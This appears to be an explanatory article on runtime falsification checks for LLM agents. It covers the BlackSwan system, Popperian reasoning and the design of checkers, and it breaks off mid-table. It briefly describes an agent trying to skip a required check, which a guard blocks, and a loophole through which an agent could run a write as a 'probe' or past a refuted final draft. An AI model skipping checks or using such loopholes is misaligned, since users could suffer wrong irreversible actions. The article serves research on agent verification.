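# Runtime falsification checks for LLM agents: testing a step against evidence that would refute it before acting

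## Agents, plans and evidence against a step

A runtime falsification check is a test that an AI agent runs on one of its own steps before taking it. The agent, or a program working beside it, writes down what it might observe if the step were wrong, looks for those observations, and holds the step back if it finds one. "Runtime" means that the check happens while the agent is working on a task, rather than during training or in a later review. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about a system called BlackSwan, is the most direct study of the technique. Most of the other evidence comes from related methods, which also inspect an action in advance but tend to check whether the conditions for it hold.

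### The agent loop, reads and writes

An LLM agent is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) that uses tools to act on an environment, such as a set of phone apps, a code repository or an online shop. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) usefully reserves the word "agent" for systems that act on an environment, whether by sensing it or changing it.

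An agent works in a loop. The model receives an instruction and produces an action, the environment returns an observation, such as printed output or an error message, and the model produces its next action from everything so far. Oh and colleagues write this accumulated context after step *t* as *c*ₜ = (*u*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), where *u* is the instruction, each *a* is an action and each *o* is an observation. In their main experiments, an action is a short piece of Python code that can call several tools and store the results in variables for later steps. An identifier that the agent read from the wrong record can therefore stay in a variable for some time before a later step uses it to make a payment. Nothing in the loop warns the agent of the mistake. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACCORD* that a deployed agent gets no signal of success or failure at the task,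 only whatever its tools return.

Some actions only read, such as listing messages, opening a document or showing what is in a shopping cart. Others write, changing the state of the environment by placing an order, deleting an email or sending a payment. Software can often tell the two apart without any judgement. Jiang and colleagues tested their system on AppWorld, a benchmark of nine simulated everyday apps in which every tool carries an HTTP method, the verb of a web request. They count POST, PUT and DELETE as writes. Where an environment has no such labels, a language model sorts the tools once, using their signatures and descriptions.

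The line between reads and writes is partly a convention. BlackSwan treats logging in to an app as a read, although a login presumably changes something on the server. In a text-based household game, it lets the agent look around or examine an object freely, but walking to a cupboard triggers the full check.

Writes also differ in how serious they are. Jiang and colleagues describe them as typically irreversible, which is true of a purchase but much less true of choosing a shirt size before the purchase. *MemTX* (2026), a system for managing what an agent holds in memory, sorts tools into reversible and irreversible ones and gates only the irreversible ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) instead checks every action that changes state, because there may be no later component that can undo a wrong one. The stricter policy seems the better default when nobody is watching, because even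 a reversible action stays in place until someone notices it.

### Why check between proposing and executing

In the ordinary loop, a proposed action goes straight to the environment. A checker (code or a model that compares a step with evidence) can run after the agent has chosen a step but before the step is executed.

An agent that checks much earlier, before it has drafted a concrete action, has to guess which facts about the user's accounts will matter. Oh and colleagues object that it has no way of knowing when it has learned enough. A drafted payment removes much of the guesswork because it names recipients and an amount, which the agent can look up.

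Checking after an action can show what actually happened. *Cordon* (2026) arranges existing safeguards for agents in five stages, from defences before planning to audit and recovery after the effect. Later stages can inspect more behaviour, but they may no longer be able to prevent an irreversible effect. Later checks can also miss silent failures, in which an action takes effect wrongly but raises no error. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) makes this its main argument for checking first. A test that never touches the damaged part passes, a reviewing model can miss a subtle fault, and no human can audit every action of a fast agent. Checking first can mean refusing a valid action, but according to the paper that mistake is recoverable.

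That last judgement holds only if waiting is harmless. A false block, which stops a correct step, does little harm when the agent is about to split a bill but may do a lot when it is about to cancel a flight an hour before departure. The check itself carries very little risk as long as it only reads. The checker can repeat a read-only query any number of times without adding side effects, using only time and computation. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) makes this point about checks that run after an action, but it applies equally to checks that run before one.

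### The dinner bill

Oh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who asks an agent to "split last night's dinner bill among the attendees". The agent looks up and confirms the amount, then does the same for the guest list on the event invitation. It misses a message in which an invitee cancelled.

Suppose the bill came to $120 and the invitation names six people, including the user, but one of the others stayed at home. The agent divides by six and sends five requests for $20 each, when it should have sent four requests for $24. Once the person who stayed at home declines to pay for a meal they did not eat, the user is $16 worse off than with a fair split. Every tool call succeeded, the bill total was right, and the names matched the invitation.

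The agent could have made that mistake in two ways. It may never have opened the messages, or it may have read the cancellation twenty steps earlier and then written the request as if it had not. Jiang and colleagues call the first kind of gap "incomplete" and the second "overlooked". They had a language model label the causes of 30 failed AppWorld runs by an agent without any checker, and 11 were incomplete and 10 overlooked. The sample is small and the labels come from a model, so the proportions deserve little weight, but both kinds clearly occur. A check that only gathers new facts would miss the second kind.

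### Claim, falsifiers, evidence, decision

The technique has four parts. The table gives the input and output of each, with the dinner bill as the case.

| Part | Takes in | Puts out | For the dinner bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The context so far and the proposed write | A statement of what this one write will accomplish for the task | "These five requests collect each attendee's share of last night's bill" |
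| Falsifiers | The context, the write and the claim | A short list of possible observations, any of which would show the claim to be wrong | A message in which someone on the list says they are not coming; an earlier request for the same bill |
| Evidence | The falsifiers, the observations already in the context, and read-only access to the environment | Observations that bear on each falsifier | The messages from the day of the dinner, including one cancellation |
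| Decision | The falsifiers and the evidence | A verdict on each falsifier, then permission to run the write or an order to withhold it | First falsifier confirmed; the requests stay unsent and the agent drafts new ones |

BlackSwan divides the same work into three stages, *expect*, *suspect* and *test*, and one language model does all three. The *test* stage covers both the evidence and the verdicts. The table's term "falsifier" corresponds to "suspicion" in Oh and colleagues' paper. The evidence may come from rereading what the agent has already seen or from a probe, a read-only action taken only to settle a falsifier.

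The claim must cover only the effect of this write, because otherwise every unfinished part of the task would count as evidence against a good step. The model states the claim and the falsifiers before it gathers any new evidence, so that it cannot adjust either of them to fit what it finds.

A verdict takes one of three values. "Confirmed" means that observations support the falsifier, and one confirmed falsifier is enough to block the write. "Dismissed" means that observations contradict it. "Deferred" means that the checker cannot settle the question, often because only running the write would settle it, as with a network that might fail in the middle of a payment. Deferred falsifiers do not block the write, so it can pass with several doubts unresolved. If the model generates no falsifiers, the write runs without any test. A pass means only that the checker confirmed none of the listed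 falsifiers, so the step may still be wrong.

### What one contrary observation can prove

BlackSwan takes its name from an example in the philosophy of science. Observing white swans can never prove that all swans are white, because the next one may be black, but a single black swan refutes the claim. Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, built an account of scientific method on this asymmetry. In his account, a theory that passes a test is supported only provisionally, since a later result may overturn it, and a theory is refuted if a conclusion that follows from it proves false. Popper also insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*), and BlackSwan requires something close to this of its list.

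This logic applies to a payment request less directly than the name "falsification check" suggests. "Everyone on the guest list came" is a claim about six people, and six successful checks would prove it. Checking that everybody came and looking for somebody who did not are logically the same test. The general claim is the assumption that nothing makes the request wrong. The host may have decided to treat everyone, or a guest may have paid in cash at the table, and no finite number of successful checks can rule out every such possibility. One bad finding is still enough to stop the payment. The logic therefore shows only that a step that passed its checks remains a conjecture. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model finds more errors when told to look for them.

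### What a refutation leaves open

Refutation is also less clear-cut in practice than in the swan example. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that nobody ever tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction from it requires further assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, the experiment shows only that there is at least one error among the hypothesis and these assumptions. Duhem wrote, "Where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, and it is now called the Duhem-Quine thesis.

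The two standard examples come from astronomy. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. They later tried to explain Mercury's departure from its predicted orbit the same way, by proposing a planet they called Vulcan, but Vulcan didn't exist and the error was in Newton's theory.

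An agent's step is a bundle of the same sort. It rests on a reading of the goal (*G*), a belief about the environment (*B*) and a tool call (*T*), and only the three together imply the intended effect (*E*):

(*G* and *B* and *T*) implies *E*; therefore, if *E* is false, at least one of *G*, *B* and *T* is false.

When the cancellation message contradicts the step, the most likely error is the agent's belief that everyone on the invitation came, and the fix is to drop a name and divide by five. But the agent may have known about the cancellation while its code took the recipients from an old variable, in which case only the call needs correcting. The agent may also have misunderstood the goal. If the restaurant charged for the empty seat, the user may have meant "attendees" to include everyone who had agreed to come, and the agent should ask. The evidence can mislead as well, since the friend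 who cancelled may have come after all, or the message may concern a different dinner. Popper granted that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because one can always dispute the observation. A confirmed falsifier can therefore still produce a false block.

The checker can stop a write without identifying which part of the bundle failed, but the agent needs that diagnosis to draft a better write. A wrong diagnosis leads it to replace one bad payment with another. BlackSwan narrows the search by tying each falsifier to a specific code element, such as a variable or parameter, and passes the verdicts and evidence to the model for the next draft.

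Popper's answer to Duhem's problem also applies here. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he allowed scientists to rescue a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, provided that the change led to new predictions that could also fail. The proposal that Neptune existed met that condition because astronomers could look for the planet at its predicted position. Similarly, a redrafted write in BlackSwan goes through the whole procedure again, with a new claim and new falsifiers.

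### The next action or the whole plan

Published systems mostly check the next pending action. They seldom have the agent write out a whole plan and note beside each step what would prove it wrong. BlackSwan and ACCORD both wait for a proposed write. *StateMirror* (2026), which looks for mistaken tool calls by coding agents, compares each proposed call with the workspace's file tree, working directory and installed packages immediately before execution. It flags the call if any of its preconditions, the conditions that must hold for an action to be applicable or correct, is false at that moment.

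Some systems do start from a complete plan but attach other kinds of checks to it. *RunAgent* (2026) takes a written plan and, at the start, has a language model derive constraints that must hold for the execution to be correct. *Soteria* (2026) formally verifies a plan before the agent begins and then guards its execution. In one trace, the model tries to skip a required check before a cancellation, and the guard blocks the call and returns the actions available at that point. The guard enforces the order of steps but has no list of observations that would show a particular step to be a mistake.

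The preference for the pending action probably arises because useful falsifiers are specific, and the agent learns the specifics late. Before it has opened the invitation, the agent does not know whose cancellation to look for, so a falsifier written at that stage could be little more specific than "the list of people may be wrong". The drawback is that a misreading at the second step may go untested until the first write that depends on it, after the agent has built several more steps on it.

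## Writing observations that would refute a step

Once the agent has drafted five requests for $20 each, it can write falsifiers about particular people and amounts. The checker looks only for these falsifiers, so their quality limits everything that follows.

### Four tests for a falsifier

A falsifier should describe something the agent can observe before the step runs, so a network failure halfway through a payment does not qualify.

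A falsifier should also be something a check can confirm or rule out. For example, one guest might think an equal split is unfair because she only had soup. The user's apps will have no record of that unless she wrote it down, so the falsifier should be a message in which she objects.

The observation should bear on the step being tested. If an agent is working out who owes what for last night, discovering that the calendar has the wrong address for next week's dinner reveals a real error but doesn't affect the calculation. In POPPER, the system described in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), language models design statistical tests of a scientific hypothesis, and another model discards any test that does not follow closely enough from it. On a set of hypotheses about which genes regulate an immune-signalling protein,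 POPPER wrongly validated 8% of the false hypotheses with this filter and 34% without it. In an agent, the corresponding error is a false block caused by a true but irrelevant finding.

Finally, the observation should be much more likely if the step is wrong than if it is right. A message that mentions last night's dinner is easy to find and is about the right evening, but guests send such messages whether or not the split is correct.

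### How much likelier

Some invented numbers show why the last test matters most. Suppose that one in five of an agent's payment requests is wrong, so the chance that this one is wrong starts at 0.20. Suppose also that a particular falsifier, such as a cancellation message from one of the recipients, turns up in 80% of wrong cases and 5% of right ones. If the checker finds it, Bayes' rule gives

P(wrong | found) = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.80.

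If the checker looks and does not find it, the same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05.

Suppose the agent instead checks whether the five names match the invitation. This check passes 95% of correct splits but also 90% of wrong ones, because most wrong splits also take their names from the invitation. After a pass, the chance that the split is wrong is 0.18 / 0.94, or about 0.19.

| Result (invented numbers) | Frequency if the step is wrong | Frequency if the step is right | Chance that the step is wrong, starting from 0.20 |
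|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifier found | 80% | 5% | 0.80 |
| Falsifier absent | 20% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Supporting check passes | 90% | 95% | 0.19 |
| Supporting check fails | 10% | 5% | 0.33 |

An agent learns almost nothing from a passed check if the check is about as likely to pass when the step is wrong as when it is right. A badly chosen falsifier can be just as uninformative.

Adding falsifiers to a list can also raise the rate of false alarms. If each of five independent falsifiers turns up in 5% of cases where the step is right, then at least one turns up in 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of those cases. BlackSwan blocks a write when even one falsifier is confirmed, so a false alarm rate per falsifier that is acceptable with one falsifier may be far too high with five.

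In practice nobody knows these percentages, and a language model's estimates are a poor substitute. Huang and colleagues tried a version of their system in which a model estimated how much likelier the data were under one hypothesis than under its rival. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 10% and got about 2% on one benchmark and 15% and 18% on two others. It seems safer to skip the numbers and ask whether the agent would expect to see the observation even if the step were right.

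### Looking outside the agent's own list

Which observation is most informative depends on how the step is wrong. In a guessing game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, a player learns that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and has to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Many players guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and propose 8, 10, 12, which fits the rule. The rule is any increasing sequence, so every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule. Only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the guess is wrong.

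Confirming tests can sometimes be useful, though. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) describes Klayman and Ha's (1987) finding that a triple that fits the guess can refute it when the guess is broader than the rule. The same holds for a list of recipients. Checking each name on the list will reveal anyone who stayed at home, but it won't reveal that a friend who joined at the last minute was left off. To find that error, the agent has to look for people who are missing from the list.

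Language models often neglect the second kind of search. Bertolazzi and colleagues had 12 models play a version of the game in which the hidden rule was a category such as "animal" and the opening examples came from a narrower one. Most models without extended reasoning used 66% to 82% of their tests on cases that fit their own guess, and the best of them found the category in 41% of games. GPT-5.2-Chat used 27% of its tests that way and found the category in 75% of games. The researchers designed the games to make tests outside the guess the useful ones, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where the agent's list is too long.

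Prompting helps some models. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested two prompts adapted from experiments on people. One has the model construct an example opposite to its last one in some respect, and the other has it track a rule and its complement together. Average success rose from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned at length before answering, but the second prompt lowered success for three of the five models that answered directly. Newer models have since replaced most of those in both studies and may need less prompting.

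Asking an agent for tests doesn't guarantee good ones. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a simulated world whose workings they had to discover. One version of the agent kept several rival explanations and screened each proposed test by which of them it could refute. Episodes in which the agent never intervened fell from 18 to 5 out of 39, but the agent established only about 0.25 more findings per episode, out of a possible 18, and the confidence interval for that gain included zero. The main difficulty was inventing a new explanation, which a task like splitting a bill does not require. Still, the result shows that an agent can run many more tests without learning much more.

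### Expect: the claim

BlackSwan's first stage, *expect*, produces the claim that the falsifiers will attack. Oh and colleagues write it as

κₜ ~ π(· | cₜ₋₁, aₜ),

where π is the language model, cₜ₋₁ the context before the step, aₜ the proposed write and κₜ the claim. The model has at most 500 characters in which to describe the state that should hold if the code succeeds. It must leave out its future plans, and it may use words such as "all", "only" or "exactly" only if this one execution would make them true.

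For the dinner bill, "everyone will have paid their share" is too broad. The requests only ask for money, so a friend who pays late would count as evidence against a good step. "Five requests for $20 will be pending" is too literal, since it would be true even if one of the five had stayed at home. A usable claim is that the requests ask the people who attended for their shares of last night's bill. Oh and colleagues allow a falsifier to contradict either the claim or the user's task, which gives some protection when the model's claim is too literal.

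### Suspect: the list of falsifiers

The second stage, *suspect*, takes the same context and write, adds the claim, and produces the falsifiers:

Sₜ = {s₁, …, sₖ} ~ π(· | cₜ₋₁, aₜ, κₜ).

Before the model writes observations that would refute a step, a static analysis (a program that reads code without running it) lists the variables the code sets and the tool calls it makes, in the order they would run. For each call, it lists every parameter, including optional ones the code leaves at their defaults. For example, the function for requesting money might have an optional visibility setting that makes requests public by default. If the agent's code never mentions that setting, a model rereading the code could easily miss it, but the analysis includes it.

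The model then writes up to five falsifiers, each at most 1,000 characters long and checkable by reading the environment. It attaches each one to an item from the analysis, such as the variable that holds the recipients. This keeps the model from listing everything that might be wrong in the user's accounts, because an error matters only if it affects the write through some part of the code. The instructions also rule out "generic caution", and the model may return an empty list.

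These limits do not always hold. In one AppWorld run, the user wanted to disable the alarms for meetings that coworkers had cancelled by email. The agent had found two cancellations and proposed deleting the alarm for one of them. The model generated two objections and confirmed both. The first, that the code deleted the alarm instead of disabling it, was an excellent falsifier. The second, that the code left the other alarm alone, counted an unfinished part of the task against the current step, which the narrow claim was supposed to prevent. The first objection was enough to justify the block, but if the step had correctly disabled the first alarm, the second could have caused a false block. For WebShop, a simulated online shop, Oh and colleagues added an instruction to defer objections that a step selecting one product option leaves the others unselected.

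When the agent proposes to end the task, the model asks different questions. It goes through the instruction and lists anything that may not be done yet, attaching each item to the task instead of to a piece of code. This stage runs at most twice per task. Without it, no check would cover a payment request that the agent forgot to draft.

### Five kinds of falsifier

Oh and colleagues name five kinds of error for the model to consider. The dinner-bill example after each definition below is invented.

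| Kind | What the falsifier asserts | Example for the dinner bill | Part of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The step acts on records other than those the task names | One of the five recipients wrote that they were not coming | The list of recipients |
| Incomplete set | The task names more records than the step covers | Somebody who is not on the invitation wrote to thank the user for dinner | The list of recipients |
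| Wrong value | An argument or function is not what the task means | The card statement shows a larger charge than $120 because the receipt left out the tip | The amount |
| Hidden state | Something already in the environment changes what the call does | The payment app already holds a request to the same people for the same dinner | The call that creates the requests |
| The task's words | The task asks for something that the step does not do | The app has a separate function for splitting a bill, whose description matches "split" more closely | The call that creates the requests |

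The model derives the first four kinds from the proposed action. For the last, it uses a table that it fills in when it first lists an app's functions. For each thing the task asks that app to do, the model copies the relevant words of the task, names the function that does it, and quotes the part of the function's description that shows this. The table has at most eight entries per app.

The guest who cancelled falls under "wrong object" and the unexpected guest under "incomplete set", so the list prompts the model to search both inside and outside the group of people it selected. That probably helps with the bias that Bertolazzi and colleagues found. In the alarm task, the model later raised the possibility that its search for "cancel meeting" had missed cancellations worded differently, and it had. Oh and colleagues' ablation, which changes or removes parts of a system to see what they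 contribute, does not vary the list of kinds, so the gain from these particular five is unknown.

### Repairing a vacuous falsifier

"Some of the recipients may be wrong" is not a falsifier because it describes no observation, even though it names a part of the code and concerns the right step. A model could write it about any list of people. A checker that receives it must either invent its own test or defer judgement and let the write through.

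A first repair might be "there is a message about a change to the dinner plans". The checker can look for that, but plans change for many reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that such a message exists in 90% of wrong cases and 60% of right ones. Finding it raises the chance of error only from 0.20 to 0.27. This version is worse than the vague one because the checker can confirm it, and would then block 60% of correct requests.

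A better version is "one of the five recipients sent a message, after the invitation went out, saying that they would not come or had not come". It specifies the people, the period and what the message must say. A change of restaurant no longer counts, nor does a cancellation by somebody the agent has already left out. This version still misses a guest who cancelled by phone, and it can mislead if somebody cancelled but then came. The checker can reduce the second problem by reading later messages from the same person.

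### Why the list comes before the evidence

Oh and colleagues compare BlackSwan's fixed list to preregistration, in which scientists record their hypotheses before collecting data.

Suppose the model could write falsifiers while it was reading. It opens the invitation, where all the names match, then writes "a recipient may not be on the invitation" and dismisses it at once. Because the model had already read the names, the dismissal was certain whether the step was right or wrong. The chance of error therefore stays at 0.20 instead of falling to 0.05, although the record shows a falsifier that the model tested and dismissed. A model could also wrongly reject a step by reading the whole inbox and treating the strangest message as a refutation, since most inboxes contain something strange.

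A fixed list also makes omissions visible, because the *test* stage has to return a verdict on every falsifier. If the model skips a difficult one or replaces it with an easier question, that verdict will be missing.

Oh and colleagues say that a model that raises and checks concerns in one loop tends to raise only those it expects to resolve easily. They cite Huang and colleagues for this, who make the statistical argument that the guarantee on false positives holds only if a test is chosen independently of the data it will use. Huang and colleagues' main experiments do not measure the tendency. Oh and colleagues' own ablation is better evidence for agents, because fixing the list of concerns in advance raised the success rate.

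POPPER applies the rule more strictly than BlackSwan. The model that designs its tests sees the names and descriptions of the available data tables and the results of earlier tests, but none of the data it is about to test. BlackSwan's model sees everything in the agent's context, so it can still choose a falsifier that the context already settles. The context should stay visible, though, because the model needs it to know whose cancellation to look for, and because some errors are revealed by evidence that the agent has read but overlooked.

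Fixing the list also has a drawback. Suppose the model is searching for cancellations and finds a message from a guest saying she paid her share in cash. If no falsifier on the list covers this, the model gives no verdict on it, and the write runs as drafted unless the model stretches a listed falsifier to fit. A scientist can report an unplanned finding and test it in the next study, but by then the agent has already sent the request. It seems sensible to let such a finding trigger a new round of *suspect* and *test*, so that the model still writes each falsifier before testing it.

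### When to write it

The agent can write most falsifiers only after it has drafted an action, but it can write some earlier because they depend only on the instruction. BlackSwan does this to a small extent by having the model fill in a table of the task's words, usually before it drafts a write in the app concerned. A note at that point that "attendees" means the people who came would be valuable, because the agent would not yet have a list of recipients to defend. It may be best to write down the task's requirements early and add falsifiers about particular records once the action is drafted.

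### Who should write it

In BlackSwan, the model that proposed the step also writes the case against it, using the same context. This context lets it trace where each variable came from, but it may also repeat its original mistake. For example, if it interpreted "attendees" as everyone invited, it may not check for cancellations. Oh and colleagues criticise earlier methods for examining an agent's record "under the very interpretation they aim to correct", but the criticism also applies to their own *suspect* stage.

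Other systems divide the work. ACCORD gives the check to a second model call with its own instructions, and POPPER uses one agent to design tests and another to run them. In *EvoBelief* (2026), the component that predicts the result of a draft action may not propose, edit or recommend actions. Otherwise, it could make its prediction come true by changing the action.

A separate checker can miss things too. ACCORD's instructions, which Oh and colleagues reprint, include an example in which the user wants to split a $120 dinner bill equally with three friends and the agent is about to send somebody $50. The checker calculates that each share is $30 and rejects the payment, but it doesn't check who paid the restaurant. If the user did, the agent should be requesting money, and correcting the amount to $30 would still send money the wrong way.

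Oh and colleagues' comparison of BlackSwan with ACCORD cannot show which source of refuting observations is better, because the two systems also use different questions. Making a separate call to the same model reduces the tendency to defend a draft, but the two calls may well share the same blind spots. Using a different model would address those blind spots more directly, but it would need to be given the full context.

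### Prose or code

BlackSwan's falsifiers are sentences, and the model decides what observations would confirm them. The alternative is an executable predicate, a piece of code that returns true or false. The falsifier about an earlier request for the same dinner translates easily:

```python
any(r.payer in recipients and r.amount == 20 and r.date >= dinner_date
    for r in earlier_requests)
```

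Code like this gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute. Its author has to decide what counts as "the same dinner", and the choice here is poor because the check would miss an earlier request for $24.

The cancellation is much harder to translate into a predicate. In the alarm task, the email the agent missed had the subject "Skip this time?" and said "Cannot make it." A predicate that searched for the word "cancel" would have returned false and wrongly cleared the step. A person or a language model can easily interpret the email, so prose is the better form when the evidence is in ordinary language.

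Executable checks cover only the conditions that someone thought to encode. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans in a simulated kitchen, runs a predicate for each precondition of each step. A plan can pass all of these checks and still end with contaminated food or an appliance left on. Separate audits look for such failures after the last step.

A falsifier can combine natural language and code. In *EvoBelief*, a model fills in fixed fields, including the observable change it expects and whether the action is feasible, blocked or unknown. After the action, a model reports whether the prediction matched, and code decides whether that report counts as evidence for any of the system's learned rules. Jhaveri and colleagues had a language model translate each guessed rule into a Python function, then ran the function to check whether a triple fit the rule. An agent could similarly write each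 falsifier as a sentence, then translate it into code where its terms are exact. It should keep the sentence, because a faulty translation can run without error and wrongly indicate that the evidence doesn't support the falsifier.

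## Testing a pending action before it runs

Once the model has fixed its list of falsifiers, BlackSwan's *test* stage looks for the observations on that list. A program called the harness runs this stage. It passes messages to the model, executes the code the model writes and returns the output. Because the harness executes the code, it can also block code from running.

### The main loop

Leaving out some bookkeeping, the algorithm that Oh and colleagues give for one task is:

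```
history = the user's instruction
repeat until the agent ends the task:
    for draft 1 to 4:
        code = the model's next action, given history
        if code only reads: stop drafting
        claim = what the code will accomplish
        falsifiers = observations that would show the claim to be wrong
        if there are no falsifiers: stop drafting
        probes, verdicts = test(code, falsifiers)
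        add code, falsifiers, probes and verdicts to history
        if no verdict is "confirmed": stop drafting
    run code
    add code and its output to history
```

When drafting stops, the harness runs the latest draft. The history keeps the falsifiers, probes and verdicts but not the claim, so the model can use in every later step what it learned from testing.

The harness also checks whether the agent has read the documentation for every function called in its draft code. If it hasn't, the harness looks up the missing documentation instead of running the code. This prevents the agent from, for example, requesting money through a function whose options it has never seen.

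### Telling reads from writes

In AppWorld, a piece of code counts as a read only if every tool call in it is a GET request (the web's method for retrieving data), a documentation lookup or a login. If the code contains even one write, all of it is held back for the check. Code that makes no tool calls is also checked. Such code can still affect later actions. For example, the result of a line that divides $120 by six may set the amount of five payments.

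The harness has to sort the calls before it runs the code. In the version of ACCORD that Oh and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, the harness parses the code into a syntax tree and looks for calls written as an app's name followed by a function's name. This doesn't require a model's judgement, but it could miss a call made in another way, such as through a variable that refers to the payment function. The rebuilt ACCORD guards the checker's own probes more strongly by making every write function raise an error instead of executing, however the code reaches it.

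An HTTP method shows whether a request changes anything only if the developer assigned it correctly. A GET request that opens an email may also mark it as read. Some environments have no such labels, so Oh and colleagues had to assign methods to the commands of the online shop and the household game. *AURA* (2026), an agent that probes its surroundings before it answers a user, instead allows or denies tools according to patterns. A pattern that allows every name beginning with "get" would also allow `get_or_create_cart`, so someone still has to check which tools the patterns allow.

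### Gathering the evidence

At the start of the *test* stage, the harness adds the pending code to the history as an action that has not run, followed by the falsifiers. It tells the model that none of the calls has had any effect and that the apps still show the world before the write. The model then works through this procedure:

```
test(code, falsifiers):
    repeat:
        reply = the model's next reply
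        if reply has a verdict on every falsifier: return the verdicts
        if reply leaves some falsifiers out: ask for the missing verdicts
        if reply is a probe that only reads: run it and show the output
        if reply is a probe that makes the pending write:
            return "deferred" for every falsifier
        if reply is a probe that makes any other write:
            refuse it and ask again
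```

The instructions tell the model not to defend the code, assume that a falsifier is true, or treat "plausibility, possibility, or expectation" as evidence. They also call for probes that can distinguish between the possibilities.

The model can often tell whether a falsifier holds by rereading the history, without making any tool calls. But when the history grows too long, the harness shortens the outputs in it, starting with the oldest, and the model has to fetch any missing value again.

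Otherwise the model writes a probe, a short piece of code that can reuse the logins and variables from earlier steps. Even a probe that only reads from the apps can alter the pending action by overwriting a variable. If the probe stores its results in `recipients`, and the pending code takes its list of people from `recipients`, the probe has changed the payment. The rebuilt ACCORD prevents this by running each probe inside a function, where it cannot reassign the agent's variables.

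If a probe would change something that the pending code leaves alone, the harness refuses it, because the agent may still redraft the code and would then be working in an altered environment. If the probe would make the pending write itself, the harness defers every falsifier, on the reasoning that only running the code could settle them. This second rule seems to be a weakness, because deferred falsifiers do not block the code. A model that tries to send the payment requests as a "probe" ends the test and gets them sent, even if one more search would have found the cancellation. Refusing both kinds of probe would prevent this.

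Some environments allow few useful probes. In the household game, the agent can probe only by looking around, listing what it is carrying or examining something nearby. Examining a cupboard repeats what the agent saw when it arrived, and walking to another cupboard counts as a write, so it can't be used as a probe. Each probe also uses one of the game's 50 commands. A falsifier such as "the mug is in a different cupboard" is therefore hard to check unless the agent has already visited that cupboard.

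### Confirmed, dismissed or deferred

The model gives its reasons for each verdict in at most 400 characters. To confirm a falsifier about the task's wording, such as the suggestion that another function fits the word "split" better, the model must quote a line from the documentation or an earlier output.

A dismissal is more reliable when the model has searched thoroughly. In the alarm task, the agent's first search, for "cancel meeting", found only two of the three cancellations. With the invented numbers from the dinner bill, a thorough search that finds nothing lowers the chance of error from 0.20 to 0.05. If a narrower search would find the falsifier in only 40% of wrong cases instead of 80%, with the same 5% of false alarms, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 0.12 / 0.88, or about 0.14. The model could dismiss the falsifier after either search. For the online shop, Oh and colleagues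 guard against one version of this problem. They tell the model to defer the falsifier that no product fits the task, and not confirm it, if the only evidence for it is a failed search.

Oh and colleagues allowed a write to proceed despite deferred falsifiers, because only running the write could settle doubts such as a possible network failure. If such doubts could block a write, the agent would never make any payments.

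That argument does not cover every deferral. If a guest cancelled by phone, there is no message to find, and sending the request would not reveal the cancellation until the guest complained. The instructions also make the model defer a falsifier that is only a different reading of the user's words, such as taking "attendees" to mean everyone who accepted, though the user could settle that in a few seconds. Oh and colleagues suggest, as future work, that an agent should ask the user when the same doubt keeps coming up. For a payment, it would probably be worth asking the first time, because deferring a falsifier does not reduce the chance of error.

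### What happens after the fourth draft

If the model confirms none of the falsifiers, the harness begins the model's next turn with a statement that nothing stops the code, and the code runs unchanged. If the model confirms one, the harness begins the next turn with the verdicts and the reasons for them, and the model continues from there with a new draft.

In Oh and colleagues' runs, each verification allows at most 50 probes and each step at most three redrafts. A single step can therefore involve up to four drafts, 20 falsifiers and 200 probes, though a typical step uses far fewer. In each verification, the model made on average fewer than one read that the agent had not already made.

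Because redrafts are limited, the rule that one confirmed falsifier blocks a write does not apply to the fourth and final draft. A comment in the algorithm reads "the last draft runs even if blocked". The model tests this draft like the others, but if it finds a cancellation, the harness adds the finding to the history and sends the payment requests anyway.

BlackSwan is therefore a corrective loop. It gives the agent up to three chances to replace a bad step, but a step the checker has refuted can still run. A hard gate would prevent this by stopping at the limit and handing the decision to the user.

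BlackSwan rejects 54% of the actions it checks. If every draft failed at that rate, independently of the others, the exception would let a refuted write through in about 9% (0.54⁴) of the steps that go to testing. The true share may be lower because each redraft responds to the evidence against the last one, or higher on ambiguous tasks, where the same objection can apply to every draft. The rebuilt ACCORD has a similar override after three rejections in a task, but it rarely matters because ACCORD rejects so little. In one run of 417 tasks, ACCORD rejected 171 actions, and the override let through three more that it would otherwise have rejected.

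The exception makes sense in a benchmark, where an agent that stops halfway fails the task, so running a doubtful action can only help its score. But a user whose money is at stake may well prefer an unfinished task to a wrong payment. A version of the algorithm for real accounts should change what happens at the limit, at least for writes the agent cannot reverse.

### How the dinner bill ends

Oh and colleagues do not say how their dinner-bill example ends, so the ending here is invented. It is modeled on the alarm task. In that task, the model found the missed email by searching for other words for cancelling, such as "postpone" and "cannot make". The model then opened the email, checked that the matching alarm was still on, and redrafted the code to disable all three alarms.

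The agent has drafted five requests for $20 each, and the model has written three falsifiers. One of the five guests is called Priya.

| Falsifier | Probe | Observation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
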